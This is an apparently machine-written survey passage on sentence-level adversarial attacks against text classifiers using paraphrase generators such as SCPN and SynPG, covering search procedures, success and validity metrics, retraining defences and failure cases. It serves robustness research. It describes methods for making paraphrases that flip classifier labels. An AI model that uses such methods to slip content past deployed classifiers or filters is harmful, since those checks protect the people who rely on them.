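# Paraphrase generators as a source of adversarial sentences: what SCPN, SynPG and their successors can reach, and how fluency limits label flipping

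## How an attack searches among paraphrases

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although it classified the original correctly and a human reader would give both versions the same label. In the best-known cases, a change too slight to see alters the predicted category of an image. Text has no equivalent because, as *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) points out, two different strings of words are never quite indistinguishable. Attacks on text therefore need another standard, and most require the altered text to keep the meaning of the original.

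Sentence-level attacks apply that standard to whole sentences. The attacker takes a sentence that the victim classifier (the classifier under attack) labels correctly and feeds it to a paraphrase generator, a model that restates a sentence in different words or a different order. The attacker then searches the paraphrases for one that the classifier labels incorrectly. The attack can therefore find only sentences that the generator can produce.

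Morris and colleagues define an adversarial example by a goal and a list of constraints. The goal is usually any wrong label, though an attacker may want a particular one. The constraints fall into four groups, which limit changes in meaning, grammatical errors, changes to characters, and signs of tampering. Morris and colleagues illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?". Changing "summer's" to "winter's" changes the meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the grammar. A version full of digits and stray letters changes too many characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and grammar but looks tampered with, because Shakespeare never wrote "gonna". Paraphrase attacks drop the limit on changed characters, since a good paraphrase may share few of them with its original, and keep the other three.

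The attacker needs a paraphrase that leaves the correct label unchanged, and uses sameness of meaning as a proxy for this. The proxy is reasonable for sentiment and topic classification, the tasks in most experiments on paraphrase attacks. It can fail on other tasks, such as telling Modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

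### The search written out

Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, put the task in one line. Let x be the original, y its correct label, and S(x) the set of texts that mean the same as x. The attacker wants

x* = argmin L(x′), over all x′ in S(x),

that is, the rewrite x′ with the smallest loss L, where the loss measures how far the classifier still is from a mistake. Their loss takes the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y, subtracts the logarithm of the highest probability it gives to any other label, and replaces a negative result by zero. If a two-way classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original, the loss is log 0.9 − log 0.1, about 2.2. A rewrite that brings the probability down to 0.6 has a loss of about 0.4, and one that brings it to 0.45 has a loss of zero, because the label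 has changed.

Nobody can list S(x), so an attack works within a search space, which is all the rewrites that a given generator could produce for x under the attack's settings. From this space it draws a finite candidate set. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, describe this as a search procedure of size K, a rule, possibly a random one, that returns at most K candidates for each original. A candidate is a flip if the victim classifier labels the original correctly but gives the candidate a label different from the original's true label. The comparison uses the original's true label because nobody has yet read the candidate.

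One sound paraphrase that the classifier mislabels proves that the classifier is vulnerable at x, but a list without a flip doesn't prove that it is robust there, because paraphrases outside the list might still flip the label. Even a long run of failures only limits how high the search procedure's success rate could be. By the formula that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give, if 100 independent trials all fail, that rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

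When the list of paraphrases is short, an attack can simply take the first one that flips the label, or the one with the smallest loss. Longer documents require a better method because the number of possible versions grows exponentially with the number of sentences. Ten sentences with five rewrites each make 6^10 versions, about 60 million, since each sentence can also stay unchanged. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) uses a greedy procedure for this case. At each step, it generates versions that each replace one sentence with one of its rewrites, then keeps the version with the highest classifier score for the label the attacker wants. It repeats this until the score passes a threshold or the attack has rewritten a fixed share of the sentences.

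A paraphrase generator's output is not always in S(x), so each candidate also has to pass tests. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, give an unusually explicit set. They reject a rewrite if a language-inference model estimates a chance of 0.2 or more that it contradicts the original, if a second model scores its similarity to the original below 0.8, or if a third estimates a chance below 0.5 that it is acceptable English. After trial and error, they also required that the lengths differ by at most 30 characters and that the rewrite not begin or end with a phrase such as "however" unless the original does. The first three tests rely on models that make errors of their own.

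### Changing words and changing the sentence

"There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" is a sentence from a set of film reviews. A word-substitution attack swaps words but keeps the sentence structure, as in "there is no joy in watching a youngster suffer". With five synonyms for each of the four content words, such an attack can reach 6^4 = 1,296 versions, counting the original, all of the form "there is no … in … a …". *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) gives a rewrite that synonym swaps cannot reach. Its generator, SCPN, produced "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", which has almost the same words in a new order. A sentiment classifier that had labelled the original correctly got this rewrite wrong.

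In word substitution, neighbouring candidates differ by one swap, so an attacker can keep a swap that lowered the loss and add another. Moraffah and Liu observe that two paraphrases of the same sentence have no such defined relation. An attacker can therefore rank a list of paraphrases but has no obvious next step from the best one.

### Parses, templates and back-translation

Some generators take an instruction about the form of the sentence they are to produce, and the instruction comes from a constituency parse. This is a tree that divides a sentence into phrases and the phrases into smaller parts. "She drove home." is a sentence (S) made of a noun phrase (NP), a verb phrase (VP) and a full stop. The noun phrase contains a personal pronoun (PRP), "she". The verb phrase contains a past-tense verb (VBD), "drove", and another noun phrase, whose only member is the singular noun (NN) "home".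 To feed the tree to a model that reads sequences, Iyyer and colleagues drop the words and write the rest on one line, with brackets to show what belongs to what:

(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))

A user who wants a paraphrase would have to supply the full linearised parse of a sentence that does not exist yet. This is difficult, so they shorten it to a template, the top two levels of the parse tree. The template for "She drove home." is (S(NP)(VP)(.)), a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase and the full stop. *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs* (Huang and Chang, 2021) uses "He eats apples." as its example. The full parse of that sentence differs because it has a present-tense verb and a plural noun, but the template is the same. A template fixes the outline of a sentence and leaves the length and internal structure of each phrase open.

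The rewrite about the suffering child follows the template (S(PP)(,)(NP)(VP)), which starts with a prepositional phrase and a comma. Not every sentence fits every template. A long sentence with several clauses can't be rewritten as a bare noun phrase, and a statement forced into a question template no longer asserts anything. Moraffah and Liu attribute the low similarity scores of paraphrase-based attacks to such forced changes.

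Back-translation is an older way to get paraphrases and needs no parse. A machine translates an English sentence into another language, such as Czech, and then back into English. The result rarely matches the original wording exactly. The same method can produce training data on a large scale. ParaNMT-50M contains over 50 million sentence pairs, each made up of an English sentence from a Czech–English corpus and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart.

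Back-translation alone stays close to the form of its source. Iyyer and colleagues found that 28.7% of back-translated sentences had the same template as the input, even in a sample where the reference paraphrase usually had a different one. The changes they show are mostly to individual words. In one of their examples, back-translation harmlessly replaces "frailty" with "weakness" but also replaces "ruthlessness" with "recklessness", which changes the meaning.

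### What the attacker learns from the classifier

Moraffah and Liu classify black-box attacks, in which the victim classifier's internal workings stay hidden, by what the attacker learns from submitting a text. In a blind attack, the attacker gets no response and has to submit a paraphrase without finding out whether it worked. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees the predicted label and can try candidates until one flips it. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the probability of every class and can tell a candidate that nearly worked from one that had no effect.

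Moraffah and Liu classify SCPN as blind because the generator uses no feedback, but Iyyer and colleagues do not evaluate it in a fully blind setting. They generate ten paraphrases of each original and call the original "broken" if at least one gets a wrong label. Counting this way gives the attacker ten attempts or, equivalently, label feedback. An attacker who could send only one of the ten, without knowing which ones worked, would do much worse.

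### The usual measures

The attack success rate, the main result in most papers, is the share of correctly classified originals for which the candidate set contains at least one flip. A flip counts even if it is no longer a paraphrase, provided it passes any automatic tests the attack applies first, and these tests vary from study to study. They can affect the success rate more than any improvement in the search. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, stricter tests lowered the success rate of one word-substitution attack by more than 70 percentage points.

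Validity is the share of flips in which people judge that the rewrite keeps the original's true label. Iyyer and colleagues measured it by giving 100 randomly chosen adversarial examples to three crowd workers each, who picked a label without being told the original's. This measure comes closest to what matters, but it is expensive, so samples are small. If 75 of 100 examples are valid, the sampling error is about eight points either way. A valid rewrite may still change the meaning. For example, a rewrite that loses half the content of a negative review counts as valid if it remains clearly negative. To test meaning directly, Morris and colleagues ask judges whether the change preserved it. They warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", since people may say yes to sentences that differ in a few words but mean different things.

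Most studies use a similarity score instead of a human judge. A model called a sentence encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a common choice, reaches a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard benchmark, which is good but leaves plenty of room for error. Encoders can miss changes in word order, and one that simply averages word vectors gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same embedding. Thresholds do not carry over from one encoder to another. Morris and colleagues had to require 0.98 before people agreed, on average, that word swaps had preserved the meaning, while Roth and colleagues require 0.8 for whole-sentence rewrites scored with a different encoder.

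Perplexity is a rough inverse measure of fluency. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. If every word had a probability of 1/100, the perplexity would be 100. A low value means that the text is predictable. Perplexity cannot measure a change of meaning because the original sentence is not part of the calculation, so a dull paraphrase with the wrong meaning can still score well. Rare names worsen the score of even a well-written sentence. Values from different language models are not comparable.

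Moraffah and Liu report the increase in grammatical errors from original to rewrite, as counted by LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules. Such rules catch "a grates, lanky flick", but they flag little in "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which an attack studied by Morris and colleagues substituted for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The program also has trouble with film-review data that is in lower case and has punctuation separated from the words.

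### The size of the candidate set

Under the "at least one flip" rule, the success rate depends heavily on how many candidates the attacker may try. If each candidate flips the label with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip among K candidates is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For illustration, if p is 0.1 for a given generator and classifier, the attack succeeds 10% of the time with one candidate, about 65% with ten, and about 99% with 48, the number that Roth and colleagues generate for each original.

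Real candidates overlap, and the gain from more of them is smaller. If the ten were really five sentences, each in two trivially different versions, the chance would be 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Roth and colleagues print an example of how close the versions can be. From a sentence about net sales that "decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million" their attack produced six flips, and all six say that net sales "were limited to" the new figure, with small differences in the article, the capital letter and the last number. (Four of the six cut the last number short, to "EUR 59" or "EUR 59.9" without the million. They passed every automatic test.)

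Differences between originals have a similar effect. Suppose half the originals never flip and the other half have a 20% chance of flipping with each candidate. The average is still 10%, but ten candidates now succeed for only 45% of originals, because extra attempts on the half that never flips are wasted.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measured how the flip rate grows with the number of candidates for FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment, using 185 sentences with up to 40 paraphrases each. They found a flip for about 11% of the sentences with random subsets of four candidates, about 31% with 25, and about 39% with all of them. If the candidates had been independent and the sentences equally hard, 11% at four would imply roughly 52% at 25. Overlap and uneven difficulty therefore reduced the gain considerably, but the rate still almost tripled with no change to the generator or the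 classifier. A success rate from ten candidates cannot be compared directly with one from 48, and no simple formula converts one into the other, because the amount of overlap depends on the generator. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari ask that every failed attack be reported with its search procedure, which makes sense for successful attacks too.

### Why flips collect the bad paraphrases

A generator can produce mostly sound paraphrases and still yield mostly invalid flips. In another example with invented numbers, 200 of 1,000 candidates have lost the meaning of the original and the other 800 are sound. The classifier changes its label on 50% of the bad paraphrases, whose new meaning may well deserve a different label, and on 5% of the sound ones. That makes 100 invalid flips and 40 valid ones, so about 71% of the flips are invalid. A judge would find about 80% of a random sample of the candidates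 acceptable, but only about 29% of the flips.

The attack selects paraphrases that change the label, and losing the original meaning is one of the most reliable ways to change it. A human check of the generator's ordinary output therefore cannot replace a human check of the selected paraphrases. Iyyer and colleagues did both checks, on separate samples.

With the same invented numbers and ten independent candidates per original, the success rate, or the chance of at least one flip, is 1 − 0.86^10, or 78%. The chance of at least one valid flip is 1 − 0.96^10, or 34%. Multiplying the 78% success rate by the 29% validity gives 22%, which is too low because an original with several flips needs only one valid one. Most papers report at best a success rate and a validity figure, and readers cannot work out from these two how many originals have a valid flip.

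A better classifier raises the share of flips that are invalid. If it errs on only 1% of sound paraphrases but still changes its label on half of the bad ones, the attack finds 8 valid flips and 100 invalid ones, so 93% are invalid. A filter that removed three quarters of the bad candidates and none of the sound ones would cut the invalid share in the first example from 71% to 38%. Real filters also remove some sound paraphrases, most likely those furthest from the original wording.

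## SCPN: paraphrases made to fit a sentence template

SCPN, the syntactically controlled paraphrase network, takes a sentence and a template and produces a paraphrase that roughly follows the template. Earlier programs could turn a statement into a question, for example, but they relied on handwritten rules and covered only a few forms. Iyyer and colleagues wanted a system that learns such changes from examples, which required millions of sentence pairs with the same meaning and different structures.

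### Training data from back-translation

They took the pairs from ParaNMT-50M, a back-translated corpus that Wieting and Gimpel (2017) built by machine-translating the Czech half of CzEng into English. Wieting and Gimpel chose CzEng after comparing four Czech–English collections. It has 51.4 million sentence pairs, many from film subtitles. Its sentences average 13 words, against 24 to 26 in the other three, and their parse trees vary more. Machine translation also tends to work better on short sentences. Translating the Czech took more than 10,000 GPU hours. One resulting pair is "it was good in spite of the taste" and "despite the flavor, it felt good".

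Many pairs in the corpus are not true paraphrases. Two experts rated 100 pairs from each of five similarity-score bands. In the top band, 86 pairs had the same meaning apart from unimportant details, compared with 33 in the middle band and 2 in the lowest. The failures in the lowest band often arose because the original collection had matched a Czech sentence with the wrong English one. Wieting and Gimpel estimate that the corpus contains about 30 million strong paraphrase pairs, though weighting their ratings by the size of each band gives a figure closer to 26 million. The English is good throughout, with no grammatical errors in at least 87 of the 100 translations from each band. A generator can therefore learn fluency from nearly all of the corpus, but only a little more than half of it is useful for learning to preserve meaning.

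Iyyer and colleagues parsed both sentences of each pair so that SCPN could learn syntax from them. Call the sentences s1 and s2 and their parses p1 and p2. SCPN receives s1 and p2 and learns to produce s2. In the example above, it receives "it was good in spite of the taste" and the parse of a sentence that opens with a prepositional phrase and a comma, and has to produce "despite the flavor, it felt good". Iyyer and colleagues also used each pair in reverse, to keep SCPN from merely learning to imitate the translation program's output.

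This method needs no human labels, because the parse of the second sentence describes the change of form. However, the training data depends on the parser. With over 50 million pairs to process, Iyyer and colleagues used a faster but less accurate version of the Stanford parser.

### The network

SCPN consists of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the state, from each item to the next. One LSTM encoder reads the original sentence in both directions. Another reads the linearised target parse from left to right. A two-layer LSTM decoder then writes the paraphrase, word by word or, for rarer words, fragment by fragment. At step t it computes

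h_t = LSTM([w_{t−1}; a_t; z_t]).

Here h_t is the decoder's new state, which determines the probability of each possible next word. The three inputs, joined end to end, are the embedding of the previous word (w_{t−1}), a weighted average of the encoder's states for the original sentence (a_t), and a weighted average of the states for the target parse (z_t). Like any LSTM, the decoder also uses its previous state, which the formula omits.

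An ordinary paraphrase or translation network of this period has the first two inputs, and SCPN adds z_t. The weights in z_t, like those in a_t, change at every step. This technique is called attention. The network scores each encoded item v against the decoder's state u by computing uᵀWv, where W is a learned matrix, and gives more weight to items with higher scores. A linearised parse can run to hundreds of symbols, too many to compress into one list of numbers. With attention, the decoder can draw mainly on the part of the parse it is filling in, such as the opening prepositional phrase.

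A copy mechanism lets the decoder take a word directly from the original sentence, which ought to help with names and other rare words.

Iyyer and colleagues also trained a version of SCPN without the target parse, z_t. This version kept the input's template 38.6% of the time, compared with 28.7% for plain back-translation, and mostly changed individual words. Both versions of SCPN learned from pairs produced by machine translation. The variety in SCPN's output therefore comes from specifying the parse, which leads the model to make changes that are present in the data but that it seldom makes without a parse.

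### From a template to a full parse

SCPN learns from full parses, but an attacker will normally have only templates. In early experiments, Iyyer and colleagues fed templates to SCPN directly. The output often lost the original meaning and tended to be short and formulaic. They concluded that the network relied on the full parse for sentence length and clause order, and a template gives little information about either.

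They therefore trained a second network, the parse generator, with the same architecture. It takes the full parse of the original and the target template, and learns to produce the full parse of the paraphrase. To paraphrase a new sentence, the user parses it, chooses a template, runs the parse generator to get a full target parse, and gives that parse to SCPN along with the sentence. The parse generator sets the length and complexity of each phrase from the structure of the original alone, because its input contains no words.

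The generated parses match the requested template 99.9% of the time, but the finished sentences match it much less often. When Iyyer and colleagues gave SCPN the true parse of the reference paraphrase, 64.5% of its outputs had the right template, compared with 51.6% when they gave it a generated parse. They suggest that small differences in the lower levels of a generated parse, such as a missing or misplaced phrase, cause decoder errors. Exact matching is a strict test, since many of the misses differ from the template by a single phrase. Still, an attacker who asks for ten templates should expect only about half of the sentences to have exactly the requested form.

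Kumar, Ahuja and colleagues (2020), in *Syntax-guided Controlled Generation of Paraphrases*, object that the two-stage design is slow and that writing a tree as a line of brackets loses information about how its parts depend on each other. They also suspect that errors accumulate over the two stages, which would explain why SCPN did badly in their tests with little training data. Their competing system reads the tree directly, in a single stage.

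### How good the paraphrases are

Before running any attacks, Iyyer and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each of 100 paraphrases. The sentences came from a held-out part of ParaNMT-50M, and the sample included only paraphrases whose template differed from the original's. With templates as input, 62.3% of SCPN's ratings were "grammatical paraphrase", 19.3% "ungrammatical paraphrase" and 18.3% "no paraphrase". Plain back-translation scored 65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%. With only 100 sentences, differences of two or three points are too small to be meaningful, so controlling the form seems to reduce quality little, if at all.

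Both systems have a fairly high error rate, however. Even after filters had removed the worst of SCPN's output, more than a third of the rest was ungrammatical or not a paraphrase. The test sentences also resembled the training data, which was mostly short and conversational, whereas an attack on film reviews applies the same network to longer, denser sentences.

### The settings of the attack

Iyyer and colleagues drew ten templates at random from the twenty most frequent in ParaNMT-50M. With one paraphrase per template, each original sentence has at most ten candidates, and using all twenty templates would give only twenty. Even a small word-substitution attack has far more candidates, but SCPN's differ much more from one another.

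Two filters remove failed paraphrases. A candidate must have an overlap of at least 0.5 with the original in n-grams (words or short word sequences) and a similarity score of at least 0.7. Iyyer and colleagues set both thresholds after looking at how different values affected the output.

The similarity score comes from an embedding model by Wieting and Gimpel, which averages the embeddings of words and of three-letter strings. The filter can therefore catch a paraphrase that drops important words, but not one that keeps the words and swaps their roles. Like SCPN, the embedding model was trained on ParaNMT-50M, so the filter may accept mistakes that are common in that corpus.

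Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues released their code, training data and trained models, and other researchers have often used SCPN as a ready-made attack, including Huang and Chang in their test of SynPG. The settings have not always stayed the same. OpenAttack, a software library of attacks on text classifiers, contains a version with ten fixed templates. They ask for:

- a plain statement, made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase
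- a statement that opens with a prepositional phrase, an adverb or a subordinate clause (three templates)
- two clauses joined by a conjunction
- a verb phrase alone, as in a command
- a noun phrase alone
- a fragment that consists of a subordinate clause
- a verb phrase with a list marker, such as a number, in front of it
- a question with a word such as "why" or "how"

About half of these forms cannot hold a complete statement, so for a typical sentence from a film review, only about five of the ten candidates have a good chance of being paraphrases. The library's version submits all ten to the victim classifier, with no overlap or similarity filter, and returns the first that flips the label. Its success rate therefore includes flips that the original attack would have rejected.

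Any flip among the ten paraphrases was enough for Iyyer and colleagues, so they did not need a rule for choosing one. An attacker who can submit only one paraphrase does need such a rule, but *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024), which uses SCPN as a baseline, reports finding none in the SCPN paper or its code. It instead submits all the paraphrases to the classifier and keeps the one that scores highest on confusing the classifier and on mutual implication (how far the paraphrase and the original imply each other). This changes the attack, because the choice among SCPN's candidates now depends on the classifier's responses.

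### Results on film reviews and sentence pairs

Iyyer and colleagues attacked classifiers for two tasks. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences from film reviews, often long and elaborate, which the classifier labels as positive or negative. SICK contains pairs of short, simple sentences, and the classifier decides how they relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The attack paraphrased only the first sentence of each SICK pair. Both classifiers were bidirectional LSTMs, a standard choice in 2018, with accuracies on unaltered test data of 83.1% for SST and 82.1% for SICK. For comparison, Iyyer and colleagues also tested the classifiers on the ten most probable back-translations of each original sentence.

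The table gives the share of broken originals, the share of adversarial examples that crowd workers judged valid in samples of 100, and the product of the two.

| Task | Generator | Broken | Validity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | about 32% |
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | about 14% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | about 26% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | about 17% |

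SCPN broke twice as many film-review sentences as back-translation and about two thirds more of the SICK pairs, partly because its candidates are more varied. The ten most probable outputs of a translation program are usually close variants of one sentence, so back-translation gets fewer distinct attempts. Iyyer and colleagues tried a search method that forces the translations to differ more, but crowd workers judged 49% of them to be no paraphrase at all, a much higher share than for the sentences SCPN produced from templates.

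The product is a rough estimate of the share of originals with a valid flip. SCPN still leads on that measure, at 32% against 14% on SST and 26% against 17% on SICK. The estimate tends to be too low because an original with several flips needs only one valid flip to count. With samples of 100, the nine-point gap in validity between the two generators on SST could be due to chance, as could the smaller gap in the other direction on SICK.

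The denominator is also uncertain. Iyyer and colleagues describe the broken figure as a percentage of held-out examples. If those include sentences the classifier already misclassified, the success rate among correctly classified originals is higher, around 50% for SCPN on SST.

Measured validity can be too low or too high. Crowd workers sometimes disagree with the official label even when a sentence is unaltered, so some flips may count as invalid for reasons unrelated to the paraphrase. The paper doesn't report how often this happens. Workers also have to choose between "positive" and "negative", so one who guesses will match the original label about half the time. Suppose half of all flips were meaningless, and workers guessed on those and made no mistakes on the rest. Measured validity would still be 75%, close to the reported 77.1%. The real share of meaningless flips is probably much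 lower, but the test can't rule out a share that high.

Two of the paper's successful adversarial examples are not faithful paraphrases, though neither obviously changes the label. "The characters are interesting and often very creatively constructed from figure to backstory" became "the characters are interesting, and they are often built from memory to backstory". The paraphrase loses the praise for creativity and replaces "figure" with "memory", but most readers would still call it positive. Another review began with the words "moody, heartbreaking" and went on to praise the film's natural style. Its paraphrase drops both adjectives and describes a man instead of the film, so that "he" is "filmed in a natural, unforced style".

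Back-translation flipped labels mainly by replacing words. Iyyer and colleagues found it alarming that such simple changes, made without knowledge of the classifier, could break a fifth of the examples in both datasets. The LSTM classifiers were weak by later standards, so these rates don't indicate how well SCPN works against newer models such as BERT.

### Retraining on the paraphrases

Iyyer and colleagues also used SCPN as a defence. They paraphrased the SST and SICK training sentences with the templates used in the attack, gave each paraphrase the label of its original, and retrained the classifiers on the enlarged data. The share of broken examples fell from 41.8% to 31.4% on SST and from 33.8% to 19.8% on SICK. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets barely changed, going from 83.1% to 83.0% on SST and from 82.1% to 82.7% on SICK.

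Retraining on back-translations cut the share of SICK examples broken by back-translation from 20.4% to 11.2%. On SST, it barely changed that share (20.2% before, 20.0% after) and lowered test accuracy by almost a point. Iyyer and colleagues attribute this to the lack of syntactic variety in the back-translations.

They caution that the experiment shows robustness only to the templates that SCPN used. An attacker with other templates might do as well as before. They suggest using more templates and choosing them to suit the task, but did not test either idea. They also did not report whether a classifier retrained on SCPN's paraphrases resists back-translation, or whether one retrained on back-translations resists SCPN's paraphrases.

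The same overlap can arise in later work. *Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations* (2022) describes a similar test, in which classifiers are trained on extra paraphrases in four templates and then evaluated on adversarial examples from the official SCPN script. All four templates are among the ten in OpenAttack's version of SCPN. If the official script uses the same list, the test partly measures robustness to sentence forms that were already in the training data.

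Evidence from another task suggests that the caveat matters. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) retrained a model that answers multiple-choice questions about a passage, using examples from one type of attack at a time. None of the attacks used paraphrases. After training on passages with misleading sentences inserted, the model's accuracy under that attack rose from 62.3% to 88.0%, but its accuracy on misspelt text fell slightly. They then inserted sentences that contained the correct answer, which should have made the questions easier. The original model scored 95.8% on these and the retrained model 19.7%, apparently because it had learned to reject answers that appeared in inserted sentences, even correct ones.

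SCPN's retraining figures could hide a similar effect. A classifier counts as robust if it keeps its original label, even when the paraphrase has lost so much meaning that the label should change. About 23% of SCPN's label flips on SST were invalid before retraining. Iyyer and colleagues did not measure validity again afterwards, so part of the improvement may come from classifiers that learned to ignore changes that should affect the label.

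### Sentences that SCPN cannot reach

The template largely determines what SCPN can do with a sentence, and many templates suit only some sentences. Iyyer and colleagues illustrate this with "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes". A template that opens with a subordinate clause produces "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief", which is close enough in meaning. A rarer template with three noun phrases produces "look at the time the thief comes". In another example, a template for a fragment that starts with an interjection turns "with the help of captain picard, the borg will be prepared for everything" into "oh, come on captain picard, the borg line for everything".

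The SCPN paper marks only these last outputs as failures, which is lenient. A milder template turned the sentence about the Borg into "the borg here will be prepared for everything". This is grammatical and fits the template, but it leaves out Captain Picard. An attack that checks only those two properties would accept it.

SCPN also drops clauses when a template has no room for them. One sentence describes a man called Damian who encouraged the speaker, criticised him and always made him "go a little deeper". Given only the template, the parse generator made no slot for the criticism, and the paraphrase left it out. The full parse of the reference paraphrase did include a slot for it, but SCPN filled that slot with "he told me". Iyyer and colleagues suggest choosing templates by sentence length, so that long sentences get templates with more parts.

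Kumar and colleagues tested SCPN with target parses taken from unrelated example sentences. They note that it tends to copy the example's length, so if the example is too short, the paraphrase stops abruptly or drops part of the content. Given "how do i predict the stock market?" and the form of "can a brain transplant be done?", it produced "how can the stock and start?". A question about "mobile apps you can't live without" became "what are the best ways to lose weight?", which is fluent but has nothing to do with apps. Kumar and colleagues selected these examples to show the advantages of their own system, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are.

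Parser errors can have the same result as a bad choice of template. In one case that Iyyer and colleagues analyse, a character named Grishanov thinks that Zacharias did not deserve to die, and is aware of the irony of his own situation. The parser misread the structure of the reference paraphrase, and the resulting template had no place for Grishanov. In SCPN's version, Zacharias did not deserve to die and "he" was aware of the irony, so the awareness now seems to be Zacharias's. The error is hard to detect with a similarity score because nearly all the remaining words are correct.

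SCPN also changes little of the vocabulary. It replaces some words, such as "burglar" with "thief", but mostly rearranges the existing ones. The training data contain bolder rewrites, such as the ParaNMT-50M pair "greetings, all!" and "hello everyone!". Even if SCPN produced such a paraphrase, the overlap filter, which is there to protect the meaning, would reject it because the two sentences share no words. A classifier that depends heavily on particular words may therefore withstand an SCPN attack and still fail on a freer rewrite.

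Finally, the attack does not steer SCPN towards the classifier's mistakes. SCPN produces the same ten sentences whichever classifier is under attack, and the attack fails if none of them flips the label. Word-substitution attacks such as HotFlip choose the most damaging word using the classifier's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the input. Iyyer and colleagues suggest that a similar signal could guide the choice of templates, but leave this to future work.

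### Quiz questions and reading passages

SCPN does much worse on text that is dense with facts. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, tried it on questions from Quizbowl, an American quiz competition. Each question is a paragraph of about 130 words, with clues about a person, work or event that go from obscure to easy. SCPN handles only single sentences, so they paraphrased each sentence separately, even where a word like "he" referred to someone in an earlier sentence. The results were often ungrammatical or repetitive, or lacked information.

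They then made the task easier and paraphrased only the shortest sentence of each question, often the final clue. Of 200 randomly chosen paraphrases, just six kept all the original information, or 3%. These are some of the cases they print:

| Original | SCPN's paraphrase | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| german author of the sorrows of young werther and a two-part faust | german author of the sorrows of mr. werther | loses a name |
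| name this elegy on the death of john keats composed by percy shelley | name was this elegy on the death of percy shelley | gives a false clue |
| identify this play about willy loman written by arthur miller | so you can identify this work of mr. miller | unsuitable template |
| he employed marco polo and his father as ambassadors | he hired marco polo and his father as ambassadors | success |

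The elegy is the worst case for an attack. The paraphrase makes Shelley the dead poet instead of the author, so the clue now describes a different poem, and a system that changes its answer has made no mistake. In the successful case, SCPN changed one verb and kept the sentence structure, which could also have been done with a synonym list.

Wallace and colleagues were surprised by the lost names, because the copy mechanism should have preserved them. The mechanism allows the model to copy words but does not force it to, and when a template has no room for a phrase, the model drops the phrase and any names in it.

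The 3% here and the validity of about 77% on film reviews differ partly because the two studies defined validity differently. Wallace and colleagues asked whether a paraphrase kept all the information, while Iyyer and colleagues asked whether people still chose the same label. A film review often keeps its label when a name is dropped, but in a quiz question the name may be the only clue to the answer. Much of SCPN's validity on sentiment therefore comes from the label depending on only a small part of the sentence.

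Reading comprehension falls in between. Si and colleagues used SCPN to paraphrase the sentences of reading passages for the multiple-choice test mentioned above. They used each sentence's own template as the target, which requires the smallest possible change of form. Even so, human annotators found 15 of 50 sampled questions unanswerable, 13 of them because key information was missing. Other templates produced more varied paraphrases but even fewer valid questions.

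The accuracy of four models on the full set fell by 9 to 12 percentage points, but the unanswerable questions alone could explain the drop. RoBERTa answered 83.7% of the original questions correctly. If it did equally well on the 70% that remained answerable and guessed among four options on the other 30%, it would score about 66%. It scored 72.3%, and the other three models also did better than this calculation predicts. The estimate is rough because it relies on a sample of 50, but it gives no reason to think that the paraphrases exposed a weakness in the models. Si and colleagues left the paraphrases out of their benchmark.

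## SynPG: the same control without paraphrase pairs

SCPN learned from tens of millions of paraphrase pairs, which require a large translated corpus and a good translation program to produce. Huang and Chang designed SynPG, the syntactically controlled paraphrase generator, for languages and subjects without such pairs. Like SCPN, SynPG takes a sentence and a target parse or template, but it learns from single sentences. In training, it receives a sentence's words and structure separately and learns to reconstruct the sentence. To paraphrase a sentence, the user keeps the words and supplies a different structure.

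### How SynPG learns from single sentences

SynPG has two encoders and a decoder, all Transformers. A Transformer compares every item in a sequence with every other item but ignores their order, so designers normally add a positional encoding, which marks each item's place. Huang and Chang leave this out of the semantic encoder, which reads the original sentence. That encoder therefore receives a "bag of words", such as "he", "eats" and "apples", with no information about their order. The syntactic encoder reads the linearised parse, which contains no words, and keeps the positional encoding. The decoder uses attention to draw on both encoders and writes a sentence from left to right.

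Let x be a training sentence with the words x_1 to x_n, x̄ the same words without their order, and p_x the parse of x. If y_i is the word that the decoder writes in place i, the loss is

L = −Σ log P(y_i = x_i | x̄, p_x, y_1, …, y_{i−1}), summed over i from 1 to n.

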